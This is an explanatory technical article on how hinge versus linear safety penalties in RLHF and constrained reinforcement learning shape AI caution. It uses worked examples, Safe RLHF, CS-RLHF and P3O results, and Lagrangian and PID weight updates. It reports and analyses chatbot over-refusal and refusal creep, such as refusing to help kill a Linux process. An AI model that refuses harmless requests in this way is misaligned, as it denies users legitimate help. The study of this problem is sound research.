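# Penalties for violations only versus rewards for extra safety: how the shape of a training objective affects AI caution

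## The two kinds of penalty, and what over-caution means

Developers usually train an AI system to do a task well while keeping harm below some limit. A training objective is the formula that combines these two demands into one number. One kind of penalty subtracts points only when harm goes over the limit. Another subtracts the same points but also adds points when harm is under the limit, and it adds more the further under the limit harm stays.

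In theory, this choice can determine whether a chatbot answers a harmless question or refuses it. But the effect is hard to isolate, because researchers who change the shape of the penalty usually change something else in the same experiment.

### Training with a helpfulness score and a cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard part of how developers turn a raw language model into a chatbot. Lambert (2026) divides it into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

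A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits the score in two. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe against a list of 14 kinds of harm. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a separate cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

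The cost of a response, C, measures how harmful it is, with higher numbers being worse. The limit, d, is the highest acceptable cost. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model to put unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below, which makes zero the natural limit. The violation is the amount by which a response's cost exceeds the limit, and the safety margin is the amount by which it falls below. With the limit at zero, a response with a cost of +4 has a violation of 4, and one with a cost of −9 has a safety margin of 9.

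A bigger violation has a clear meaning, but it is less clear what it means for one harmless answer to have nine times the safety margin of another. The difference is partly a by-product of the rankings. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that when annotators compare two harmless responses, the cost model still has to give the less safe one a higher cost. Harmless answers therefore spread out below the limit, and a refusal can have a much lower cost than a good answer.

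Given both models, the problem is to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost within the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual form, which is to maximise average helpfulness, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, while keeping the average cost at or below the limit. A per-response constraint is stricter because it requires every response to stay within the limit. Dai and colleagues first wrote the per-response version, then replaced it with the average because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee safety for every possible response.

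### The hinge penalty and the linear penalty

To train on such a constraint, researchers commonly fold it into the score:

score = helpfulness − λ × penalty

The penalty weight λ sets how many points of helpfulness one unit of penalty is worth. The two penalties are:

- hinge penalty: max(0, C − d)
- linear penalty: C − d

If a response is above the limit, raising its cost by one unit lowers its score by λ under either penalty. If a response is below the limit, lowering its cost by one unit raises its score by λ under the linear penalty but doesn't change it under the hinge, because the hinge penalty is already at its minimum of zero. The linear penalty has a slope of 1 on both sides of the limit, while the hinge has a slope of 1 above the limit and 0 below it, with a corner at the limit.

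Pandit and colleagues compare their objective with that of Safe RLHF, which they write as helpfulness minus λ(C − d), averaged over responses. Their replacement first averages the cost, then passes the excess over the limit through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. During training, each update therefore includes a push towards lower cost only while the mean cost is above the limit. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, also use a ReLU, but they apply it to each response separately and average afterwards.

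The linear penalty is "symmetric" in the sense that it rewards safety margin at the same rate as it penalizes violations. The word could also describe an objective that penalizes deviation from a target in either direction, such as the squared distance from the limit, but neither penalty here does that. The hinge neither rewards nor penalizes extra safety, and the linear penalty keeps rewarding it however large the margin gets.

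The same choice comes up in robot control, where Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object to both shapes. They argue that a hinge acts only after a violation, so it gives the robot no incentive to stay clear of the limit beforehand. With a penalty whose slope never flattens out below the limit, the reward for staying far below it can outweigh the reward for the task, and the robot may never reach its goal. They prefer a capped incentive, which rewards safety margin only up to a fixed total.

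### Over-refusal and refusal creep

An over-cautious robot takes a long detour or never arrives. An over-cautious chatbot mostly refuses.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts into harmful ones, which a model must refuse; benign ones, which are clearly harmless; and "over-refusal samples", which are harmless but which a model is likely to reject by mistake. A single word, such as "kill", often triggers the mistake. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Lambert quotes a chatbot that told a user who wanted to kill a Linux process that it would not help harm "Linux processes or any other living being".

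*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) defines over-refusal more broadly, as any refusal to perform a benign task, however sensitive the material. A chatbot that will not translate a threatening letter is therefore over-refusing, provided that translation is a benign task. The paper also counts responses that offer alternatives without answering the question as refusals. Caution also comes in degrees. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test of biology prompts, includes a level of partial compliance between a full answer and a refusal, for responses that take on the task but hedge and leave out something substantial.

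Refusal creep is a rise in over-refusal across training steps, training rounds or model versions. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), it can arise when developers strengthen safety training to make a model reject more toxic prompts, and the model also starts to reject a disproportionate share of prompts that merely resemble them.

Something similar can happen from one release to the next. Weidener and colleagues compared refusal rates on benign prompts with those on dual-use prompts, which involve dangerous pathogens or toxins. The gap between the two rates was 65% smaller for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions, but Opus 4.7 was no better at detecting the dual-use prompts.

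Results like these are not good evidence of a penalty's shape. Weidener and colleagues attribute Anthropic's refusals to the access path rather than to the model's weights, because 99.8% of the refusals carried the same reason code, which looks more like a few standard templates than case-by-case judgement. Lambert similarly considers it inaccurate to blame the training method alone for the older Linux-style failures, since system prompts and the developers' data guidelines also shape refusals, and many chat applications run separate safety filters.

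### One request, three answers

A small example with invented numbers isolates the effect of the penalty. Suppose a model can respond to a request with a full answer that includes a risky part, a careful answer that leaves that part out, or a refusal. The limit is zero and the penalty weight is 1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Cost | Score with linear penalty | Score with hinge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
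| Full answer | 10 | +4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Careful answer | 8 | −1 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| Refusal | 1 | −9 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The costs are realistic in size. Peng and colleagues measured a mean cost of +6.24 for Alpaca-7B, a small open model, before safety training and about −13 after.

The refusal scores higher under the linear penalty. It is nearly useless to the user, but it gets nine points for its safety margin, while the careful answer, which was already within the limit, gets only one. The hinge gives no points for either margin, so the careful answer scores well above the refusal.

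The linear penalty scores the refusal highest even without the risky answer. Suppose the request is entirely harmless and the only options are an ordinary answer (helpfulness 8, cost −1) and the refusal. The ordinary answer still scores 9 and the refusal 10, so the objective leads to over-refusal when applied exactly as written.

The linear penalty can favor the careful answer, but only if its weight λ is between 0.4 and 0.875. The scores are 10 − 4λ for the full answer, 8 + λ for the careful answer and 1 + 9λ for the refusal. The careful answer beats the full one when 8 + λ > 10 − 4λ, which means λ > 0.4. It beats the refusal when 8 + λ > 1 + 9λ, which means λ < 0.875. With a lower weight the model learns to give the harmful full answer, and with a higher weight it learns to refuse.

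Under the hinge, the full answer scores 10 − 4λ, the careful answer 8 and the refusal 1. The careful answer beats the full answer at every weight above 0.5, slightly higher than the linear penalty's threshold of 0.4 because the hinge doesn't reward the careful answer for its small margin. The careful answer also beats the refusal at any weight, so a developer who is unsure of the right weight can guess high without teaching the model to refuse.

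Dai and colleagues encountered the narrow range when they trained a real model with a linear penalty at seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved one goal at the expense of the other. The middle weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than their method, which adjusts the weight during training. Because all of these runs used a linear penalty, they are good evidence that its weight is hard to set, but they don't show whether a hinge would have been easier to tune.

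Another oddity of the linear penalty is that changing the limit cannot change which response wins unless the weight also changes, because it shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose the developer raises the limit from 0 to 4, so that even the full answer is acceptable. With the hinge and a weight of 1, the full answer now wins, with 10 points against 8 and 1. With the linear penalty and the same weight, all three scores rise by 4, to 10, 13 and 14, and the refusal still wins.

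### What the example takes for granted

The arithmetic above uses exact costs, applies the hinge to each response separately and assumes the cost model is accurate. The result depends partly on each of these assumptions.

Suppose the measured cost of every response is off by 3, too high half the time and too low half the time. Under the linear penalty these errors cancel on average, but under the hinge they don't. The careful answer's measured cost is +2 half the time, which is penalized, and −4 the other half, which earns no reward, so its average score drops from 8 to 8 − λ. The refusal is so far below the limit that the errors never push it over, so it still scores 1 and wins when the weight λ is above 7. The hinge therefore also has a weight above which refusal wins, though it is much higher than the linear penalty's 0.875.

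Averaging can take away more than that. Pandit and colleagues' version applies the hinge to the mean cost. While that mean is above the limit, the cost of every response counts at the full rate, including the refusal's −9, so the training pressure is the same as under the linear penalty.

The cost model can also make mistakes. Pandit and colleagues, who were arguing for their own cost model, report that the Safe RLHF one gave a reply telling a user not to attempt social engineering a score of 0.70, which is on the unsafe side. They attribute such errors to words like "dangerous" and "unethical". A hinge penalizes an imaginary violation just as it does a real one. If the cost model scored the careful answer at +2 and the weight were 5, that answer would get 8 − 10 = −2, and the refusal would again score higher.

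Actual training runs do not match the simple prediction either. Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with a per-response hinge and reached a mean cost of −13.85, while the released Safe RLHF model, trained with a linear penalty on the average, had a mean cost of −12.50. The hinge therefore produced a slightly larger safety margin, even though it doesn't reward extra margin. The two methods also adjust their weights by different rules, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the shape of the penalty. It remains to be asked whether the hinge's advantage holds under noise, averaging and imperfect cost models.

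## Penalties with a fixed weight

The simplest way to train with a penalty is to choose its weight in advance and keep it fixed. In theory, a hinge penalty then enforces the limit at any weight above some threshold, while a linear penalty needs exactly the right weight, which doesn't exist for some problems.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent observes a state, such as a car's position and speed, and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, J_R(π).

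A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, attaches a cost to each step as well. In the form that *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives, with a single cost, the problem is:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_C(π) is the expected total cost. A chatbot fits this framework as a one-step process, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. J_R is then mean helpfulness and J_C is mean cost, so the usual CMDP constraint is an average constraint.

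With a linear penalty of fixed weight λ, the agent can learn from the reward r − λc using any standard algorithm, because subtracting λ times the total cost is the same as subtracting λ times the cost c at every step. A hinge on the total cost doesn't split up this way, because whether one step's cost counts depends on the costs at all the other steps.

### Why a finite weight can be enough

The optimal Lagrange multiplier, λ*, is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the developer loosens the limit. If raising the limit by 0.1 increases the best achievable reward by 0.2, λ* is about 2.

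According to the exact penalty theorem, a hinge penalty has the same solutions as the constrained problem if its weight λ is finite but larger than a threshold λ*. Above the limit, each extra unit of cost adds at most λ* points of reward and λ points of penalty, so a violation lowers the agent's total when λ is larger than λ*. Below the limit, the penalty is zero and only reward counts, so the agent gains nothing by stopping short of the limit.

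In an invented example, the highest mean helpfulness a chatbot can reach at mean cost c is 8 + c − c²/20, and the limit on mean cost is zero. Helpfulness rises at a rate of 1 at the limit, so λ* = 1. The table shows the mean cost under perfect optimisation for each penalty, including a squared hinge, max(0, c)².

| Weight | Linear penalty | Hinge penalty | Squared hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +5 | +5 | +0.91 |
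| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.48 |
| 1.5 | −5 | 0 | +0.32 |

A weight of 0.5 is too low for either the linear penalty or the hinge. A weight of 1.5 is too high for the linear penalty, which pushes the mean cost to −5 and cuts helpfulness from 8 to 1.75. At the same weight, the hinge keeps the mean cost at the limit and helpfulness at 8.

The squared hinge also penalizes only violations, but it always leaves one, because its slope is zero at the limit and a very small violation adds almost no penalty. At the optimum, the extra reward per unit of extra cost, roughly λ*, equals the slope of the penalty, which is 2κ times the violation if κ is the squared hinge's weight. The violation is therefore about λ*/(2κ). In the example, κ = 10 leaves a violation of about 0.05, and doubling κ halves it. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, gives the general rule that smooth penalties typically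 become exact only as the weight goes to infinity, and that exactness at a finite weight requires a penalty with a corner, plus some regularity conditions.

Researchers still use squared hinges, partly because smooth functions are easier to optimise. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) combines a squared hinge with a tightened limit to leave room for error. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) also uses a squared hinge for its main method, but prefers the plain hinge for theoretical analysis when the problem itself has corners.

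### P3O

Zhang, Shen and colleagues brought the exact penalty into deep reinforcement learning in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their method, P3O, starts from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small, and adds a hinge penalty on the expected total cost.

Their Theorem 1 states that the hinge and the constrained problem share the same solutions if λ ≥ λ*. The proof is short. Let π* be the best policy within the limit. Then for any policy π:

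J_R(π) − λ max(0, J_C(π) − d)
≤ J_R(π) − λ* max(0, J_C(π) − d)
≤ J_R(π) − λ* (J_C(π) − d)
≤ J_R(π*)

The first step holds because λ is at least λ*, and the second because the hinge is never smaller than the linear penalty. The third holds by the assumption that π* has the highest score under a linear penalty of weight λ*. The last line equals π*'s score under the hinge, so no policy can score higher.

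When λ equals λ*, policies over the limit can tie with π*, so the theorem guarantees that the two problems have the same solutions only if λ > λ*. If helpfulness in the example were 8 + c, a hinge of weight 1 would give every mean cost above zero the same score of 8. The third step can also fail for a neural network, which can't represent every policy.

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with three other methods. In Circle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running around a wide circle, but leaving a narrower safe region counts as a violation. In Gather, a simple robot collects apples and should avoid bombs. The numbers are means over training runs with five random seeds.

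| Method | Circle reward | Circle cost (limit 50) | Gather reward | Gather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |

PPO-Lagrangian is the most useful comparison because it uses a linear penalty, though with a weight that changes during training. On Circle, its cost was only 55% of the limit. P3O's cost was 92% of the limit and it earned 34% more reward, as you would expect if the linear penalty was making the robot too cautious. On Gather, P3O earned 31% more reward, but the two methods' costs were almost equal, so unused allowance can't explain the gap and something else about P3O must have helped.

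P3O's weight was 20 in these runs, and the results were stable over a wide range of weights. A weight that is too high can still cause problems. P3O estimates the effect of an update using states that the previous policy visited, and Theorem 2 in the same paper gives a worst-case error that grows in proportion to the weight. *CSPO* also warns that large weights can amplify gradient noise and make a policy overly conservative.

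In *SafeRL-Kit*, a team with some of the same members (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied a hinge to the cost at each state rather than to the total, and trained simulated cars with a weight of 5. In a speed-limit task, their method earned more reward than a linear penalty with an adjusting weight (685 against 566) and had a slightly lower cost (5.4 against 7.3). In a harder driving simulator, the success rates were 73% and 74%, but the hinge had less than half the cost. Small weights sometimes failed to control the cost, while all sufficiently large ones gave nearly identical learning curves.

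These driving tasks are a poor guide to chatbots, though. Each action in them has a cost of 0 or 1, and the limit on expected total cost is 0.1, so the safety margin can never exceed 0.1 and a linear penalty has almost no extra safety to reward. A chatbot's refusal can have a margin of 9 or more.

### Where no linear weight works

In the chatbot example above, the linear penalty had one correct weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that this is true in general for convex problems, in which each further unit of cost adds less reward than the one before. They also give a simple problem where it is false.

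Their problem can be written with a cost c between 0 and 1 and a reward of −√(1 − c²), which rises slowly at first and then faster. If the limit is 0.6, the best permitted reward is −0.8, at c = 0.6. With a linear penalty, the optimum is c = 1 for every weight below 1 and c = 0 for every weight above 1, and the two tie at a weight of exactly 1. The policy therefore either exceeds the limit by as much as possible or stays as far below it as possible.

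A hinge solves this problem, but it needs a higher weight than you would expect from Theorem 1. Reward rises at a rate of 0.75 at the limit, so λ* = 0.75. But going to c = 1 gains 0.8 points of reward for 0.4 units of violation, or 2 points per unit, so the weight must exceed 2. In general, a hinge works if its weight is higher than the average gain per unit of violation for every option over the limit.

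An agent that can randomise could choose c = 1 with probability 0.6 and c = 0 otherwise. Its mean cost would be 0.6 and its mean reward −0.4, which is better than −0.8. But a linear penalty still can't single out this mixture. At a weight of 1, every mixture of the two extremes scores the same, and at any other weight, one of the extremes scores higher.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a more natural task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another place between them. If time earns the same reward everywhere, all policies score the same. With any other weights, the highest-scoring policies neglect at least one of the two regions. A hinge penalty, which applies only to the shortfall in required time, would make the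 right policy score highest at any weight above 1.

Even when a good linear weight exists, finding it can take repeated training runs. In a replication that Ramirez and colleagues report, a developer who wanted to remove half of a neural network's parameters had to solve the training problem seven times to get within one percentage point of the target. They also tested a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. With every weight they tried, the classifier either violated the requirement or overshot it and lost accuracy. They explicitly exclude penalties that apply only to violations from their criticism.

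The hinge can also be exact outside policy training. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that hinges with finite weights recover the exact solution of a constrained problem for estimating the value of actions from recorded data. Like P3O's theorem, this result concerns the ideal solution. The proof covers a version that stores values in a table, and the paper doesn't use it to analyse its practical algorithm.

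### How the penalty changes the odds between safe responses

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also changes the optimum. It is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's response probabilities (π) have moved from the starting model's (π_ref). A larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting model.

Write φ(C) for the penalty on a response with cost C, and u = R − λφ(C) for its score, where R is helpfulness. For one prompt, the objective is a sum over possible responses y:

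Σ π(y) u(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Now define a new distribution, q(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(u(y)/β)/Z, where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and q. That divergence is zero when π = q and positive otherwise, so q is the optimum:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((R(y) − λφ(C(y)))/β)

Pandit and colleagues give this formula for the hinge. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses the corresponding formula for a linear penalty to calculate the best weight before updating the model, so the weight can stay fixed afterwards.

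The formula implies that a penalty multiplies the odds of response a over response b by exp(λ(φ(C_b) − φ(C_a))/β). If both responses are within the limit, a hinge penalty, plain or squared, is zero for each, so the factor is 1 and the odds are the same as with no safety penalty. A linear penalty still multiplies the odds of a over b by exp(λ/β) for each extra unit of safety margin a has.

This example uses the same three responses as the earlier one: a full answer (helpfulness 10, cost +4), a careful answer (8, −1) and a refusal (1, −9). We assume that the starting model gives them equal probability, λ = 1 and β = 2. The capped incentive in the table is the ELU function that Hazra and colleagues considered for robots. It equals C above the limit and e^C − 1 below it, so a response can never gain more than one point from its safety margin.

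| Penalty | Full answer | Careful answer | Refusal | Refusal's share of safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 26.7% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Hinge | 26.3% | 71.5% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Squared hinge | 0.1% | 97.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Capped incentive | 20.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Linear | 7.8% | 34.8% | 57.4% | 62.2% |

Refusals become a little more common under the hinge penalty because the safe responses share the probability that the full answer loses, in proportion to the probability they already had. The probability of a refusal can't rise above 2.9%, however high the weight, whereas under a linear penalty it approaches 100% as the weight increases.

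The KL term also makes the hinge less exact. The full answer keeps a positive probability at any finite penalty weight, so a per-response hinge can make violations very rare but can't eliminate them.

A hinge on the mean cost penalizes a policy only when its average cost exceeds the limit. With the KL term, the best policy that satisfies this limit is π_ref · exp((R − λ*C)/β), up to a constant, which is also the optimum under a linear penalty with weight λ*. By the exact penalty theorem, a hinge on the mean with any weight above λ* gives the same policy, so setting the weight too high does not make the model more cautious. But when the limit binds, very safe responses still gain probability at the expense of moderately safe ones, and only a hinge on each response removes that incentive.

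### CS-RLHF: the bound

CS-RLHF (Certifiable Safe RLHF), by Pandit and colleagues, uses a mean-cost hinge with a fixed weight λ, which penalises a policy only when its mean cost exceeds a limit. They prove that the policy that maximises this objective is at least as helpful as the best policy within the limit, and that its mean cost exceeds the limit by at most ε, provided that λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value a reward can have.

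To derive the bound, let π̂ be the policy that maximises the hinge objective and π* the best policy within the limit. The second pays no penalty, so:

J_R(π̂) − λ × violation ≥ J_R(π*)

The violation can't be negative, which proves that π̂ is at least as helpful. Rearranging gives:

violation ≤ (J_R(π̂) − J_R(π*))/λ

The theorem allows rewards between −R_max and R_max, so the difference in the numerator can be as large as 2R_max, and the correct condition is λ ≥ 2R_max/ε. The published proof misses the factor of two because it assumes that the best permitted policy has a reward of at least zero. The stated bound does follow if all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, since the difference is then at most R_max.

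Two responses are enough for a counterexample to the published condition. Let the limit be 0, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, so the condition requires a weight of 10. The first response has reward −1 and no violation, so it scores −1 at any weight. The second has reward +1 and exceeds the limit by 0.15. At a weight of 10, the second scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the first, even though its violation is larger than ε. At the corrected weight of 20, it scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is lower than the first.

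This error is easy to fix, but the guarantee is also weak at the weights used in practice. The main training run used λ = 20. By the corrected formula, this weight keeps the violation below 0.1 only if all rewards lie between −1 and 1, but the training settings clip scores only at 50. CS-RLHF's costs run from 0 to 1, so if rewards come anywhere near 50, the guarantee doesn't rule out any possible violation.

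The safety half of the theorem does not favour the hinge either. Under a linear penalty, π* gets a bonus for any safety margin it has, so π̂ has to beat an even higher score and its violation obeys the same bound. But the linear penalty lacks the guarantee on helpfulness, because it can trade helpfulness for margin. The hinge's advantage in the theorem is therefore that it limits over-caution, although Pandit and colleagues present the theorem mainly as a safety result.

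### CS-RLHF: the experiments

The weight mattered in training too. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around safety training) moved below the threshold, but many stayed unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, every response was in the safe region, but many became much less helpful, including some that were only borderline. The chosen weight, 20, was a compromise.

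An ideal hinge wouldn't produce this pattern, since a high weight shouldn't affect responses that are already safe. The pattern may arise because CS-RLHF applies its hinge to the mean of each small batch, so it can affect safe responses too.

A simpler reason may be that the hinge is always active, which makes it just a linear penalty with a fixed weight. The published settings list the limit as −0.4 and −0.5, but the cost model's output is always between 0 and 1, so the mean cost is always above the limit. The minus signs could be an error in the table, because elsewhere the paper treats 0.5 as the threshold.

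Human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' method, on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, they preferred CS-RLHF 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. Those gains can't be credited to the hinge, because CS-RLHF also has a new cost model, which learns from safe and unsafe labels instead of comparisons between pairs of responses.

The revised paper addresses this by training all four combinations of cost model and objective. It tests them on a sample of the paper's prompts and on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 jailbreak prompts. The figures are percentages of responses, as judged by people.

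| Cost model | Objective | Own prompts: safe | Own prompts: safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 70.3 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 75.3 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 93.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 | 85.5 |

With the old cost model, the new objective raises the share of safe and helpful responses by about 4 percentage points on the paper's own prompts and 15.5 on JailbreakBench. With the new cost model, the gains are about 25 and 21 points. So the objective seems to help, and it helps more when the cost model is better. But CS-RLHF changes two parts of the Safe RLHF objective at once. It replaces the linear penalty with a hinge, and it fixes the penalty's weight, which Safe RLHF adjusts during training. If the limit really was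 negative, the hinge made no difference and the gain came from the fixed weight.

Jailbreak prompts are also a poor test of over-refusal. The paper measures that with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words. Human reviewers counted 225 correct non-refusals for CS-RLHF and 221 for Safe RLHF. CS-RLHF was much safer on jailbreaks while refusing harmless prompts about as often as Safe RLHF.

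## Penalties whose weight adjusts during training

A linear penalty with a fixed weight needs almost exactly the right weight, and finding it can take several full training runs. The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight, λ, during training. It raises λ when the mean cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. In theory, training ends with no incentive for excess safety. In practice, λ often climbs too high first, which makes the model too cautious until λ comes back down.

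### The Lagrangian method

The method uses the linear penalty and repeats three steps:

1. Measure the mean cost, J_C, on a fresh batch of the model's responses.
2. Update the weight: λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α is a learning rate.
3. Update the policy to increase reward − λ × (cost − d).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty weight for constraint violation. Training updates the policy to increase the combined score J_R − λ(J_C − d) and updates λ to decrease it. A solution is a policy and a value of λ that neither update would change.

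Suppose the mean cost at a solution were below the limit. The penalty would then be a bonus of λ times the safety margin, and the weight update would keep shrinking that bonus until λ reached zero. So at any solution:

λ × (J_C − d) = 0

Under this condition, known as complementary slackness, either the mean cost equals the limit, so there is no unused margin, or the weight is zero and only reward counts. A linear penalty therefore need not cause lasting over-caution on average. In the earlier example, where helpfulness is 8 + c − c²/20 and the limit is 0, the mean cost settles at 0 and the weight at 1. If the developer raised the limit to 12, the mean cost would settle at 10, where helpfulness peaks, and the weight would fall to zero.

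The theory also bounds the correct weight, λ*. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, assume that some policy satisfies the limit with a margin m to spare. λ* is then at most the difference in reward between the best permitted policy and this one, divided by m. In the example, a policy with a mean cost of −5 has a helpfulness of 1.75 and the best permitted policy has 8, so λ* is at most (8 − 1.75)/5 = 1.25. Their algorithm caps λ at a looser bound of this kind.

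Complementary slackness holds at a solution, but the updates may never settle on one. In Ramirez and colleagues' problem with a limit of 0.6, the best policy has a cost of 1 at any weight below 1 and a cost of 0 at any weight above 1. An adjusting weight would keep crossing 1, and the policy would keep switching between the two costs. It would spend about 60% of its time at a cost of 1, so the average cost over training would match the limit even though every individual policy was either over it or well under it.

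### Why the weight overshoots

The penalty weight, λ, is a running total of past violations minus past safety margins. When an unsafe model first gets down to the limit, λ is at its peak, and the linear penalty rewards the model for going further below the limit. Under the standard update, λ can fall only while the model has a safety margin, so the model has to be more cautious than the limit requires for a while before λ falls to the right level.

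A short run of the example shows how this happens. Each step adds 0.1 × c to λ, where c is the mean cost, then changes c by the slope of the combined score, 1 − c/10 − λ. The mean cost starts at +6, and λ starts at 1, which is already its correct value.

| Step | Weight λ | Mean cost | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +6.0 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 2.08 | +3.2 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 2.56 | −0.2 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 2.36 | −2.9 | 4.7 |
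| 8 | 1.71 | −4.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −3.4 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 0.30 | −1.7 | 6.2 |
| 14 | 0.06 | +0.3 | 8.3 |
| 18 | 0.63 | +2.4 | 10.1 |

The model meets the limit at step 4, but λ is then more than twice its correct value. By step 8 helpfulness has dropped to 3.2, compared with 8 at the solution. The weight then falls too far, and the cost rises above the limit again. These swings eventually die out, but a developer who stopped training at step 8 would release an over-cautious model, and one who stopped at step 18 an unsafe one.

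If λ is updated the same way but the penalty is a hinge on the mean cost, optimizing for reward pushes the cost back up as soon as it drops below the limit. From step 4 to step 18, the cost stays between −1.4 and +1.0, even though λ never falls below 2.3.

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, measured overshoot in an image classifier that was allowed to keep at most 30% of the parameters in each constrained layer. The limit was on size rather than harm, but they first updated λ in the standard way. The layers ended up between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. With a better update rule, the layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and accuracy rose to 86.2%. Because only the update rule changed, this is fairly good evidence that an overshooting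 weight can unnecessarily reduce performance.

They also tested "dual restarts", which reset λ to zero as soon as the model satisfies the constraint. A linear penalty with a weight of zero doesn't reward extra safety margin, so restarts make it behave much like a hinge on the mean. The overshoot disappeared, but some layers exceeded the limit by up to 1.2 points, and accuracy was 85.3%. Restarts are also fragile when measurements are noisy, because a single batch that appears to satisfy the constraint can reset λ while the penalty is still needed.

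### PID control

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compared the standard update to a thermostat-like device that engineers call an integral controller, which responds only to accumulated error. Such controllers are prone to overshoot and oscillation. Engineers commonly add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. Stooke and colleagues did the same for λ:

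λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current mean cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost fell. The three constants K set the strength of each term. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

The proportional term does the most to prevent over-caution. Once the cost is below the limit, Δ is negative and the term lowers λ immediately, before the running total has come down. In the run above, adding a proportional term of 0.5 × c raises the lowest cost from −4.0 to −1.0 and keeps helpfulness at or above 6.9.

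The derivative term raises λ whenever the cost is rising, even if the cost is still within the limit, and it never lowers λ. This helps prevent violations, but it can also make the model slower to use the allowance it has.

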